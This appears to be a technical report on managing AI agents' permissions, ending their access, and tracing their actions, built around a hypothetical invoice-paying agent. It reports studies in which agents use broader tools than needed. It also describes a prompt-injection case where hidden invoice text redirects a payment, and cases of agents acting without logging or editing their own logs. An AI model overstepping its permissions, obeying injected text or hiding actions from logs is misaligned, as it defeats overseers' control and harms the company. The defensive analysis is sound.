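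Agents also use powerful tools when less powerful ones would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models in 544 simulated situations. Each situation offered three less powerful tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a more powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The lowest rates were below 10%, and the highest was 64.9%.

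Temporary failures made models more likely to use powerful tools unnecessarily. When a modest tool returned an error such as a failed connection, many models switched to a powerful one instead of retrying or using another modest tool. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after one modest tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests slightly reduced the unnecessary use of powerful tools in one model and increased it in another.

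*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found even higher rates when models had to choose first among "skills" (written instructions for a type of task) and then among the tools for carrying them out. Ten models failed on 36% to 53% of the first choices and 45% to 67% of the second, mostly by choosing something broader than necessary. The second range probably overstates the danger, because the scoring counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even if it did little harm. Neither test's main trials included an instruction to prefer narrow access, and newer models may do better. But both tests undermine the common assumption that an agent needs every permission that appears in its logs.

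### Broad standing access or access for each task

The argument for broad access is that restrictions stop agents from doing useful work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running 12 programming agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of the computer and then under restrictions based on common company rules. The strictest rules allowed connections only to approved sites, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Seven tasks became impossible, every agent's success rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

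That loss is substantial, but it was measured with the same rules applied to every task, including those that plainly needed something the rules prohibited, rather than with access chosen for each task. The agents also received no explanation of the rules and discovered them only when a command failed. A company that told its agents what they could do, and gave them a way to ask for more access, might lose less.

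Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared access by role with access by task. The test used written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, and its measure of exposure weighted the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the safest. Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure of an agent with all 15 permissions. Adding a small language model that read each task description and chose the permissions in advance raised the total reduction to 84.4%.

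However, 23% of the tasks then lacked a permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a limit of 10% and a minimum standard for precision, and no version met both. The 84.4% figure also counts permissions that the system should not have removed. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed but gave 42% of tasks an unnecessary one, compared with 23% for the small model at comparable settings. Coarse permissions were part of the problem. A single permission to read databases covered both harmless and sensitive records, and accounted for a third of the small model's remaining weighted risk.

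An agent can score well on a test of security alone by doing nothing, and on a test of task success alone by having every permission. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of least privilege to measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, combine security and task success in a measure called safe success, which requires an agent to finish the task without exceeding the authority it needs. After they trained a small model to do this, safe success rose from 64% to 98% on new tasks in the same environment.

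The improvement did not transfer well to the situations designed by Yang and colleagues, where the trained model used powerful tools unnecessarily 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. Further training on similar situations reduced this to 38%. The main result comes from the best of three training runs, and the other two did noticeably worse in a smaller test. Tu and Tu conclude that such training should supplement permission checks, not replace them.

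The choice between standing permissions and access by task depends on how much an agent's work varies. The invoice agent does the same job all year, so a narrow set of standing permissions suits it, and having a model choose permissions for each invoice would add errors for little benefit. The case for access by task is stronger for a general-purpose assistant that answers email on Monday and edits a database on Tuesday, provided it can quickly get any permission the model initially left out. Broad standing access is hardest to justify for an agent that reads text from outsiders, because an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use all of that access.

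### Permissions that expire

A permission with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so its removal no longer depends on somebody taking action. If the permission to edit purchase orders had lasted a week, the developer's forgetfulness would have done no harm. In the model above, automatic expiry moves r towards 1.

Permissions that expire can interrupt work. If a permission lapses after the agent has scheduled 30 of 40 payments, somebody has to work out which suppliers are still waiting. After this has happened a few times, the developer may set the permission to renew automatically, which makes it standing access again.

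Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement in which an agent would hold a small baseline of permissions and borrow others for short periods, within limits set by its owner. Borrowing would use up a budget that refills over time, and more powerful permissions would use more of it. The agent's model would be told how much each permission uses and could return one early. A similar proposal in 2004 would have given US intelligence staff a budget of risk tokens to spend on access to documents. An agent could compare these amounts at every step without tiring, but the prospect of an audit would not deter it as it would an employee, so the system that issues permissions would have to enforce the budget.

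This proposal has no test results, and it would suit some agents badly. One rule says that no agent may have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or send data out in the same session. The invoice agent reads emails from strangers, looks up confidential prices and schedules payments, so it would break the rule by doing its job. The company could split the work between two agents, but Parkinson and colleagues concede that their method can't track data passed between unrelated agents. The system also suggests making a permission permanent if an agent keeps borrowing it, so a series of individually reasonable additions to the baseline could recreate the original problem.

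### Requests for an exact action

The agent could also ask for permission to pay one supplier $4,200 for one invoice and lose that permission once it has made the payment, so permissions would not accumulate. But a person or a system has to judge every request, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, though many of those approvals were no doubt correct.

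Anthropic responded by letting models make many of these decisions. According to Tu and Tu, its checker missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped, and outside researchers using a different test reported a miss rate as high as 81%. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests that one reason is that a checker may know a lot about the file or database an agent wants to change, but not what the user has allowed the agent to do to it. As its title indicates, stating those limits explicitly makes the checks more accurate. A checker told that the clerk had limited the task to existing suppliers could refuse a payment to a new one, even if the payment looked normal.

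### Removal based on recorded use

A company can check when an agent last used each of its existing permissions and remove any unused for, say, 90 days. This gives the finance manager more useful information than a list of obscure labels. By the summer, this check would have flagged the permission to edit purchase orders.

It would also remove the permission to read last year's orders, which the agent needs every December. A longer waiting period would avoid that mistake but leave other unneeded permissions in place for most of a year. The opposite error, keeping a permission the agent could do without, is more likely with agents than with conventional programs. If the invoice agent sometimes looks up orders with a tool that can also edit them, the log will show regular use of that tool, and the company will keep the permission.

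*Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to detect permissions that programming agents don't need. The method runs the same task twice with the same instructions, once with all the requested permissions and once with one removed, and then tests the resulting code. If the agent hits the restriction but still produces working code another way, it probably didn't need the permission for that task. The method requires a safe copy of the system and a reliable test of success. It can't rule out that some other task needs the permission, and an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next for unrelated reasons.

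The company could combine these methods for the invoice agent. It could use the log to find unused permissions, rerun a sample of old invoices without the tool that edits orders, and suspend doubtful permissions for a month before deleting them. If a payment failed, the developer could restore the permission within minutes.

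## Ending an agent's access

Removing a permission limits an agent, but sometimes the company needs the agent to stop altogether. The finance manager might discover that the invoice agent has been paying a fraudster, or the company might buy accounting software that makes the agent unnecessary. She could ask the developer to turn the agent off in either case, but the work would be quite different.

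### What survives each step

An administrator can suspend the agent's identity, which blocks new logins and new tokens but keeps the identity, its permissions and its history. Suspension is the right choice when nobody yet knows what went wrong, because it is easy to reverse.

Revoking a token cancels only that token, and the agent can use its private key to get another a second later. Rotating the credential replaces the key, which shuts out anyone who copied the old one. But the agent receives the new key, so rotation doesn't stop a misbehaving agent.

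Deleting an agent's identity removes its identifier and permissions, but its program and data may remain. For example, a program that runs every night may still start and fail to log in, and its notes about suppliers will still be stored. Retiring the agent also means dealing with the program, the notes, and any accounts and keys the agent has in other systems.

| Step | What it stops | What may survive |
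|---|---|---|
| Suspend the identity | New logins and tokens | Tokens already issued, permissions, keys, notes |
| Revoke a token | Use of that token | Other tokens, and the key that obtains new ones |
| Rotate a credential | Use of the old key | Tokens obtained with the old key, and any accounts a thief created |
| Delete the identity | New access under that identifier | Accounts and API keys in other systems, notes, files |
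| Retire the agent | The program and all its access | Backups, logs, archived notes |

A payment that the agent has already scheduled can still go through after all five steps, because the payment system will send the money on the scheduled date unless somebody cancels the payment itself. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe similar problems in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A sub-agent can keep running after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and a stored result can remain available after the right to read its source has ended. They recommend that tests of access control examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent was seen to do.

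In September 2026, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published final guidelines on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse (NIST, 2026). Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how systems issue, verify and revoke tokens. The security blogger Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, explains that even after a security team has closed an account, cancelled a token or replaced a signing key, an attacker may still be able to get in elsewhere, because a chain of systems, often with different owners, accepts such tokens. The authorization server uses the signing key to sign tokens, so a thief who has the key can make new ones, and revoking the tokens the company knows about achieves little.

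### From registration to retirement

Retiring an agent is much easier if the company prepares for it from the beginning. When the developer registers the invoice agent, the entry should list the agent's purpose, the systems where it has accounts, the location of its notes and any other agents that rely on it. The developer knows all this while connecting the agent, but may not remember it three years later.

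The company should name an owner before it issues any credentials. Otherwise nobody is accountable for the agent, and once the agent is working, the company has little reason to find an owner. The credentials should have an expiry date, and the register should record who has had access to them. If a developer once copied the key to a laptop, the company should rotate the key when that developer leaves, even if the developer never owned the agent.

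At each review, the finance manager should confirm that the company still needs the agent, in addition to confirming its permissions. She can judge whether the agent is needed more reliably than she can judge a permission label such as "orders.write". If she changes jobs, her successor should explicitly accept the agent. If something looks wrong, either manager should be able to have the agent suspended without first proving that it is at fault.

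When the company retires the agent, it should first suspend the identity and wait until after the next month-end, in case something still depends on the agent. Then it can check the scheduled payments, close the accounts in other systems, destroy the keys and archive the notes where no other agent will read them. The company should delete the identity last, because people will use it to find everything else. It should keep the identifier reserved so that nobody later mistakes a new agent for the old one.

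An agent's stored data is easy to forget when its access ends. In a sample project from Microsoft, one script deletes an agent's user account, its identity and the template behind it, in that order. The script deliberately keeps the agent's stored files, which the developer has to remove with a second script. This is a reasonable precaution, since the company may need the files to explain an old payment, but somebody has to remember to run the second script.

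The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* found that fewer than a quarter of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, and that more than 16% did not track new ones. SC Media's *Firms lack confidence securing non-human identities* puts the share without documented policies at 78%.

The survey ran online in August and September 2025 and received 383 responses from IT and security professionals, according to SecurityBrief. Oasis, which sells software for managing non-human identities, commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Most respondents counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities. The 78% figure therefore reflects how companies manage ordinary non-human identities at least as much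 as how they manage agents. A written policy is also an imperfect measure of practice, because a company may ignore its policy or remove old identities competently without one.

### When the invoice agent's owner leaves

An agent's identity usually becomes orphaned, meaning it has no current owner, when its owner leaves or changes jobs and no process links that change to the agent. An identity can also have a listed owner but be orphaned in practice, for example when the owner is a mailing list whose members each assume someone else is reading the messages.

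Suppose the finance manager resigns and the company closes her account on the evening of her last day, 18 December. The invoice agent has its own identity and acts for the company, so it keeps paying invoices, as it should. If it had been using her login, it would have stopped, and people would have noticed. But questions about unusual payments now go to a closed mailbox, and so does the next access review. If nobody answers the review, every permission may stay in place.

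The company could automatically suspend any agent without an owner. That would be safe for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but here it would stop supplier payments just before the end of the year. The company could instead pass the agent to the finance manager's boss, the chief financial officer, who may never have heard of it. The agent would then have a recorded owner, but one who can't judge whether a payment is normal.

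The company would do better to start when she gives notice, by looking up every agent she owns and asking a successor to accept each one. She and the developer can go through the invoice agent's permissions with the new owner and explain oddities such as the supplier that always bills in two instalments. If nobody has accepted the agent by 18 December, the chief financial officer can take it for 30 days, after which the company suspends it.

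Any authority that a departing employee delegated in her own name should be handled separately. If she had asked an agent to approve travel requests for her, that authority should end with her job, and her successor should decide whether to grant it again.

### Sponsors in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's Entra login and permissions system that covers AI agents, separates the two kinds of responsibility in the invoice example. According to Microsoft, "sponsors" answer for an agent's purpose and decide whether the company still needs it, while "owners" are technical administrators who manage its settings and credentials. The finance manager would therefore be the sponsor and the developer an owner.

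Every new agent identity must have a sponsor, but owners are optional. If a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra generally makes that person the sponsor. A developer could therefore become the business sponsor of an agent that pays suppliers. A group can also be a sponsor, which protects against one person's departure but makes it less clear who should act.

If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft says this means someone is always accountable for the agent. However, Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody is notified of the transfer unless the company has set up workflows for it. Without them, the chief financial officer could unknowingly become responsible for the invoice agent. The workflows can email the manager and any co-sponsors. Microsoft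 also offers them for sponsors who change roles within the company.

Entra can also make access expire. A company can give an agent an "access package", a bundle of permissions with an end date. The sponsor gets a warning as the date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access, which is a good default for an orphaned agent. However, the expiry applies only to permissions granted through an access package.

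In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that they still had to handle reviews, expiration and ownership requirements by hand and that it planned to automate more. It has since introduced preview policies that can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Another preview policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This should remove abandoned experiments, but not the invoice agent after its sponsor left, because that agent would still be working every day. It might also disable a useful agent that runs only once a year.

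Sponsors can disable an agent in an emergency, but they can't re-enable it, according to a September documentation change recorded in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). An owner or administrator has to do that. This division is sensible because a sponsor such as a finance manager can stop payments immediately, but someone who understands the fault has to restart them. If an attacker has taken over an agent, Microsoft advises administrators to rotate its credentials before re-enabling it, or to retire it.

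Agents can be difficult to stop. Unpublished agents in a Microsoft Foundry project, where developers build agents, share one identity, so disabling it affects them all. Administrators can also block agents through Conditional Access, Entra's rules for issuing tokens. But a rule that targets an agent's identity does not apply when the agent acts on a user's behalf, because the user is then the token's subject. Such a rule would stop the invoice agent's nightly run but not a payment the clerk asked it to make. Microsoft also warns that disabling all agent identities could push teams towards ordinary application accounts, which are less transparent.

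Deletion is slower than suspension. Each agent identity comes from a "blueprint", a template that can produce many of them. If an administrator deletes the blueprint, Entra deletes its agent identities in the background, but Microsoft says this may be delayed by hours or days. An administrator who wants the agents to stop immediately should disable the blueprint before deleting it. Deleted identities remain recoverable for 30 days. After the background deletion has run, restoring the blueprint doesn't restore its agent identities, so an administrator has to restore each one separately.

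Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the user accounts that some agents have for services such as email. According to its page on deletion, Entra removes these accounts automatically, but elsewhere Microsoft tells customers that the accounts remain, unable to log in, and must be deleted by hand. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports that a help article once contained a note for engineers to confirm which was true. Until Microsoft clears this up, customers should check for leftover accounts.

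### Cloudflare's four overlooked credentials

Two years before the Salesloft Drift breach, attackers broke into Cloudflare using credentials it had failed to replace. Cloudflare's own account, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, traces the intrusion to an October 2023 break-in at the login provider Okta, in which the attackers obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. The company meant to replace them all but left out those for one token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

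About four weeks later, the attackers used the token and one of the accounts to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The next day they created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep their access if Cloudflare removed the service account. They later installed remote-control software on the server, viewed 120 code repositories, and downloaded 76 of them to that server.

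On 23 November, the attackers added the service account to a group of administrators, which set off an alert. Cloudflare deactivated the account 35 minutes after the alert and found the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. The attackers' last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after Cloudflare deactivated the service account. Cloudflare then removed their software. It reported no effect on customer data or systems but replaced more than 5,000 credentials as a precaution.

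Cloudflare's staff had good reason to delete the four credentials if they were unused, since that would have broken nothing, and to rotate them like the rest if they were in use. The same reasoning applies to an agent's credentials. The four-week delay also suggests that credentials lasting a day would have been useless to the attackers unless they could renew them.

The breach is useful evidence about closing accounts, but not about how agents behave. The token belonged to a connection with Moveworks, which makes an AI assistant for employees, but the attackers used it directly and did not need to manipulate any assistant. A capable agent trying to avoid losing access could also create another account if its permissions allowed, but the breach is not evidence of this because the intruders were people.

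### The legacy test application at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an attack by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers had tried common passwords on a few accounts, slowly enough to avoid notice. According to Microsoft (2024), they got into a test environment through an old account that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

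From there, the attackers took over an old test application that had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them. They then used the test application to give the new applications a role that allows access to mailboxes, and used that role to read email in Microsoft's corporate accounts. Microsoft points out that attackers who control applications this way can keep their access even if they lose the account they started with.

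People have less reason to maintain test identities, which are supposed to matter less than those used to run the business, but this one had enough access to matter a great deal. Companies that let employees try out agents are likely to create many test identities, and Microsoft's advice to look closely at the privileges of identities no longer in use applies to them too.

The application may still have had an owner despite its age, so it would go too far to call it an orphan. Microsoft said its current policies would have required a second proof of identity, which might have stopped the attackers at the beginning even if nobody had cleaned up the application. In both this attack and the one at Cloudflare, people used ordinary software identities, so neither case supports NIST's further worry that agents will find and use orphaned credentials on their own.

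### Revocation and expiry

When a company decides to stop an agent, every system that accepts the agent's tokens has to start rejecting them. Many of these systems check a token's signature and expiry time themselves without contacting the authorization server, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Checking every request with the server would make revocation almost immediate. But a payment system, for example, would have to support such checks, and each payment would then depend on the server being available.

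The alternative to revoking tokens is to let them expire quickly. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, considers real-time revocation ideal and says that the choice of token lifetime matters for organisations without it.

If nobody can revoke an agent's token, the agent can keep acting until the token expires. At 30 actions a minute, an agent that received a 60-minute token just before the decision to stop it can take another 1,800 actions. With a 5-minute token, the maximum is 150. If the decision comes at a random point in the token's life, the averages are 900 and 75.

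These figures assume that the agent can't get another token. In practice, most agents renew their tokens automatically, because they would otherwise stop working several times an hour. The total is therefore:

actions after the decision ≤ actions per minute × (minutes until renewal stops + token lifetime)

If an administrator takes ten minutes to suspend the identity, the agent with 5-minute tokens can take up to 450 actions, and the one with 60-minute tokens up to 2,100. If nobody suspends it, there is no limit. An orphaned agent with 5-minute tokens could renew them about 105,000 times in a year without anyone having to decide that the company still needed it.

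Short credential lifetimes make a decision to stop an agent take effect sooner, but a person or system still has to make that decision. Renewal is a convenient time to make it, since the issuing system can already check the agent's software and configuration then. Kasselman and colleagues also accept statements from whoever runs the agent as evidence, so a company could make renewal conditional on the agent having a current owner and no overdue review. The invoice agent would then stop soon after its 30 days with the chief financial officer ran out, even if everyone had forgotten about it.

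Very short-lived tokens make agents more vulnerable to outages. If the authorization server fails for ten minutes, every agent with 5-minute tokens will stop, while most of those with 60-minute tokens will keep working. Short-lived tokens make sense for payments and longer-lived ones for reading a price list, with immediate revocation added where even 150 actions would be too many.

### SCIM and Shared Signals

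The invoice agent may also have separate accounts in the mail server, the purchasing database and the payment system. Closing them one at a time is slow, and the developer may miss one. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard that lets a company's central identity system create, change and remove accounts in other applications. When the company hires a clerk, the central system sends each application a request to create an account with her name and department. When she leaves, it sends each one a request to deactivate or delete the account.

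SCIM could also deactivate the invoice agent's accounts, but only in applications that support SCIM and that somebody has connected. The core standard defines only users and groups, so the company would have to represent the agent as a user or adopt an extension. An API key that the developer created inside the payment system might keep working after SCIM had deactivated the agent's account there, because the standard lets each application decide what "inactive" means.

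Shared Signals, a framework from the OpenID Foundation, lets systems quickly notify each other of security events, such as a session ending, a credential changing or an account closing. Systems subscribe to a stream of signed messages about these events. If the company suspends the invoice agent at 10:00, its identity system can send a message to the payment system, which can then refuse a token that would otherwise have been valid until 10:55. Kasselman and colleagues include the framework among the existing standards that agents should use.

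The two are complementary, since SCIM changes the accounts and Shared Signals notifies other systems that something has changed. But a Shared Signals message doesn't force those systems to act. The payment system has to subscribe, connect the message to the right agent and have a rule for what to do next. A supplier's website might receive the same message and ignore it. Short-lived tokens are a useful fallback because they expire even if the message never arrives.

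### Cancelling authority along a chain

Delegation makes it harder to stop an agent's work. In the disputed invoice example, the invoice, matching and records agents each have their own token. If the clerk cancels the task, the records agent's token doesn't automatically stop working.

Short-lived tokens can still add up to a long delay in ending access. Suppose the three agents' tokens each last five minutes, and the authorization server checks only the previous agent's token before it issues the next one. The invoice agent could exchange its token just before it expired, and the matching agent could do the same. The records agent might still be reading delivery notes almost 15 minutes after the clerk cancelled the task. The server can prevent this by making each token expire no later than the one before it, or by checking at each exchange that the clerk's delegation is still in force.

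Cancelling everything further down the chain can also go too far. Suppose an internal auditor's agent uses the same records agent:

```
clerk   → invoice agent → matching agent → records agent
auditor → audit agent                    → records agent
```

If the clerk's cancellation disabled the records agent, it would interrupt the unrelated audit. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called VERA that avoids this by cancelling a single link in the graph of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization still leads to it. Here the auditor's chain remains, so the records agent can continue working.

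That rule determines whether the agent keeps access, but the company also has to determine how much. Suppose the clerk's chain covered the delivery notes for one order from 2026 and the auditor's chain covers all the notes from 2025. After the cancellation, the records agent should be able to read only the notes from 2025. A system that records only that the agent "has access" would let it keep reading both. The company needs to limit the agent to what the remaining chains permit.

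The chains also have to be independent. If the auditor and the clerk both got their access from the finance manager, withdrawing the finance manager's authority should end both. Whether the rule applies also depends on the reason for the cancellation. It suits a clerk who no longer needs help with a dispute, but if an attacker has taken over the records agent, the company should suspend the agent at once, however many people still authorise it.

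Ending access is harder to arrange when the agents belong to different companies, as is the live graph of delegations that Ibrahim and Li proposed. It also can't remove what an agent has already learned. If the records agent saved the 2026 delivery notes in its memory while working for the clerk, the company has to delete them separately.

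## Tracing an action to its source

Stopping an agent prevents further damage but doesn't explain what it did. Suppose that on 7 December the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a $4,200 invoice from Alder Paper, a regular supplier. Ten days later, Alder complains that it hasn't been paid. The company's bank sent the money, but to an account that doesn't belong to Alder. The invoice agent can't change a supplier's saved bank details, but the payment system accepts requests that name a different account for a single payment.

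To find out what happened, the company has to answer five questions:

1. Which credential did the sender use?
2. Which agent held that credential?
3. Which version of the agent, and which running copy, made the request?
4. On whose authority was it acting?
5. Which input led to the action?

This work is called attribution. The company can answer the first four questions from records of identities and permissions. The fifth depends on what was in the model's input when it produced the request, which those records usually leave out. The company could therefore know which agent and version made the payment, and that it acted on the clerk's authority, but not why it paid a stranger.

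### Audit fields in the IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues require organisations to keep enough records to reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authority afterwards. At a minimum, the records must include:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it was acting for, if any
- the resource or tool it tried to use
- the action it requested, and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and an ID that links related records
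- any security check or risk rating that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access, and the reason for it

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that this list covers the action but not details such as the recipient. A record could meet the minimum and show that the invoice agent had scheduled a payment without naming the recipient. The list also omits the credential and the running copy of the agent, and the agent's version would appear only if the security check happened to record it. Elsewhere in the draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token) instead of the token itself.

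In this entry for the Alder payment, the fields above the gap cover the required minimum, and the company has added the rest:

```
{
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "clerk",
  "resource": "payment-system",
  "action": "payments.schedule",
  "decision": "allow",
  "time": "2026-12-07T14:12:09Z",
  "request_id": "req-58213",
  "security_check": "passed 14:00",
  "access_changes": "none",

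  "token_hash": "7be1...c4",
  "version": "3.2",
  "running_copy": "run-0412",
  "invoice": "7731",
  "amount": "4200 USD",
  "to_account": "...6619"
}
```

Some companies will have a legal reason to keep such records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The requirement starts in December 2027 for certain sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

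### What the entry shows

| Question | Answer from the entry | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The token with this hash | Very unlikely to, if the authorization server has a matching record |
| Agent | invoice-agent | A thief may have copied the token or the agent's key |
| Version and copy | Version 3.2, run-0412 | The agent may have supplied these details itself |
| Authority | The clerk | She may have approved payments in general but not this one |
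| Input | None | |

An investigator can check some of this against other records. If the agent's own log for run-0412 contains request req-58213, a thief probably didn't send it. If that run had finished at 13:50, someone else may have used the agent's identity.

The account number is the most useful detail. Alder's saved account ends in 0247, so the request already contained the wrong account when it reached the payment system, and the bank only followed instructions. But the wrong number could have come from the invoice, another email, the agent's notes or the clerk's message, or the model could have made it up. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, describes the same problem with email, where an ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent a message, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or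 the model's own reasoning.

### Finding the input

The most direct remedy is to store everything the model received during the run, labelled by source. The investigator can then search for "6619". Suppose it appears only in the invoice, in white text on a white background, after an instruction for automated systems to use this account. In that case, the agent authenticated properly and was acting for the clerk, but a fraudster's hidden text redirected it. The company still wouldn't know who the fraudster is, or whether they forged Alder's email address or broke into its mailbox.

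A text search can trace an account number to its source, but not a subtler influence, such as an email that makes a payment sound urgent. Researchers are developing methods to estimate how much each input contributed to an action. In an example from *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), an agent doing an ordinary task for a user reads an email containing an instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeys. The method identifies the email as the decisive input, then finds the malicious sentence within it. *AgentTracer* (2026) also works after an incident, locating the source of the injected text and reconstructing the steps that followed.

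*AttriGuard* (2026) warns against judging an action by whether it looks plausible, because attackers can easily make it look that way. It tests whether the user's task would still justify the action if outside material could supply facts but not instructions. A payment to an unrelated company would fail this test. The Alder payment is harder to judge, because a bank account number looks like one of the facts an invoice is supposed to supply.

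An input can also influence an action legitimately. Every correct payment depends on an invoice, and *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that signals of causal influence can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. The company therefore also needs a rule about what each source may determine. For example, an invoice could determine the amount, but the account would have to match the supplier's saved details. Under that rule, the payment system could have refused the request without detecting the hidden text.

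Booth and colleagues plan for their NIST project to cover where prompts and other inputs come from. In their concept paper, they also ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a way others can verify. But a logged intent has the same weakness as AEGIS's purpose check, since an agent misled by a forged invoice would record only that it meant to pay Alder.

### Tamper-evident logs

The developer who built the invoice agent might be tempted to edit its log if the payment turned out to be his fault. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent edits but makes them detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, uses a common method called a hash chain. Each entry receives a hash computed from its own contents, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash:

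hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

H is a function whose output changes completely if a single character of its input changes. If the developer alters entry 500, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. If he corrects that hash, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A program can recompute the chain from the beginning and report the first break.

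An administrator with full access could rewrite every entry from 500 onwards and recompute their hashes. To detect that, the company has to keep a recent hash somewhere the administrator can't change it, such as with an outside auditor. Some designs publish these hashes on a blockchain. But as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges, this doesn't automatically prove who wrote an entry, that someone authorised the action or that the entry is true.

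A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment, *Hearsay* by Dai and colleagues, in which researchers omitted or fabricated 28 entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain flagged none of them, but a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Zhao shows why the second log matters with a proof that compares two histories. In one, the agent made only the payments in its log. In the other, it also made an unapproved payment and didn't log it. The log is identical in both, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it, even if it is signed. A claim such as "a person approves every payment" is therefore easier to disprove than to confirm. One payment without an approval disproves it, provided the approval records are complete, but confirming it requires evidence that no payment is missing from the log.

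The company can trace the invoice agent's payments fairly well because the agent can only pay through the payment system, which keeps its own log. An agent that edits files on its own machine may leave no record except the one it writes.

### From a signature to an intention

Non-repudiation means having enough evidence of an action that a party can't plausibly deny it. The term traditionally refers to sending or receiving a message, according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026). The paper applies it to scientific results and argues that the researcher shouldn't hold the key that signs the record, because they could use it to sign invented results.

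The same concern applies to the invoice agent's log. Only the agent should have access to its private key, so that the company can show that the agent sent a request. Somebody outside the developer's team should hold the key that signs the log, which lets the company show that the team didn't invent the log later. A company that uses one key for both purposes has weaker evidence for both claims.

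Even if the Alder request has a valid signature from the agent's private key, the investigator has to rule out a copied key before concluding that the agent sent it. The request also came with a token identifying the clerk, but she may have approved that token in the morning for any payment, so it isn't evidence that she approved this one.

The agent's log might show that the user clicked "yes" in its chat window at 14:11, but that is only the agent's own record. Zhao constructs a similar case, in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms it in the chat, but the authorization server has no matching approval. The email was unauthorised under the firm's policy, though the user may have wanted to send it.

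An approval recorded by the authorization server, naming the amount and the account, would be much better evidence, but somebody else might have used the clerk's unlocked computer. Zhao's proofs assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from its holder. That is reasonable in a mathematical model, but an investigator has to check it. Even if the clerk did approve the payment, she may have seen "Alder Paper, $4,200" and not realised that the account number was wrong. The signature would then show that she approved a payment to a fraudster, although she intended to pay Alder.

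### Shared accounts and found credentials

Attribution can fail much earlier when an agent and its user share an account. Suppose a programming agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account, a practice NIST criticised in August, and a folder disappears. The laptop's records list the developer as the user who deleted it. If they also show which program issued the command, the investigator may be able to trace the deletion to the agent. Timing can also help, since a person is unlikely to type forty commands in ten seconds. But either the developer or the agent could have made a single deletion, and an agent that can edit the developer's files may also be able to edit its own log. Giving the agent a separate account on the laptop would settle most such cases, provided the agent couldn't switch back to the developer's.

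A similar problem arises when several agents share one service account. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's signed log shows three emails, but the mail system shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell which happened without another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the mail system. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes giving every agent on a platform its own identifier, which the platform never reassigns, so old log entries would stay unambiguous.

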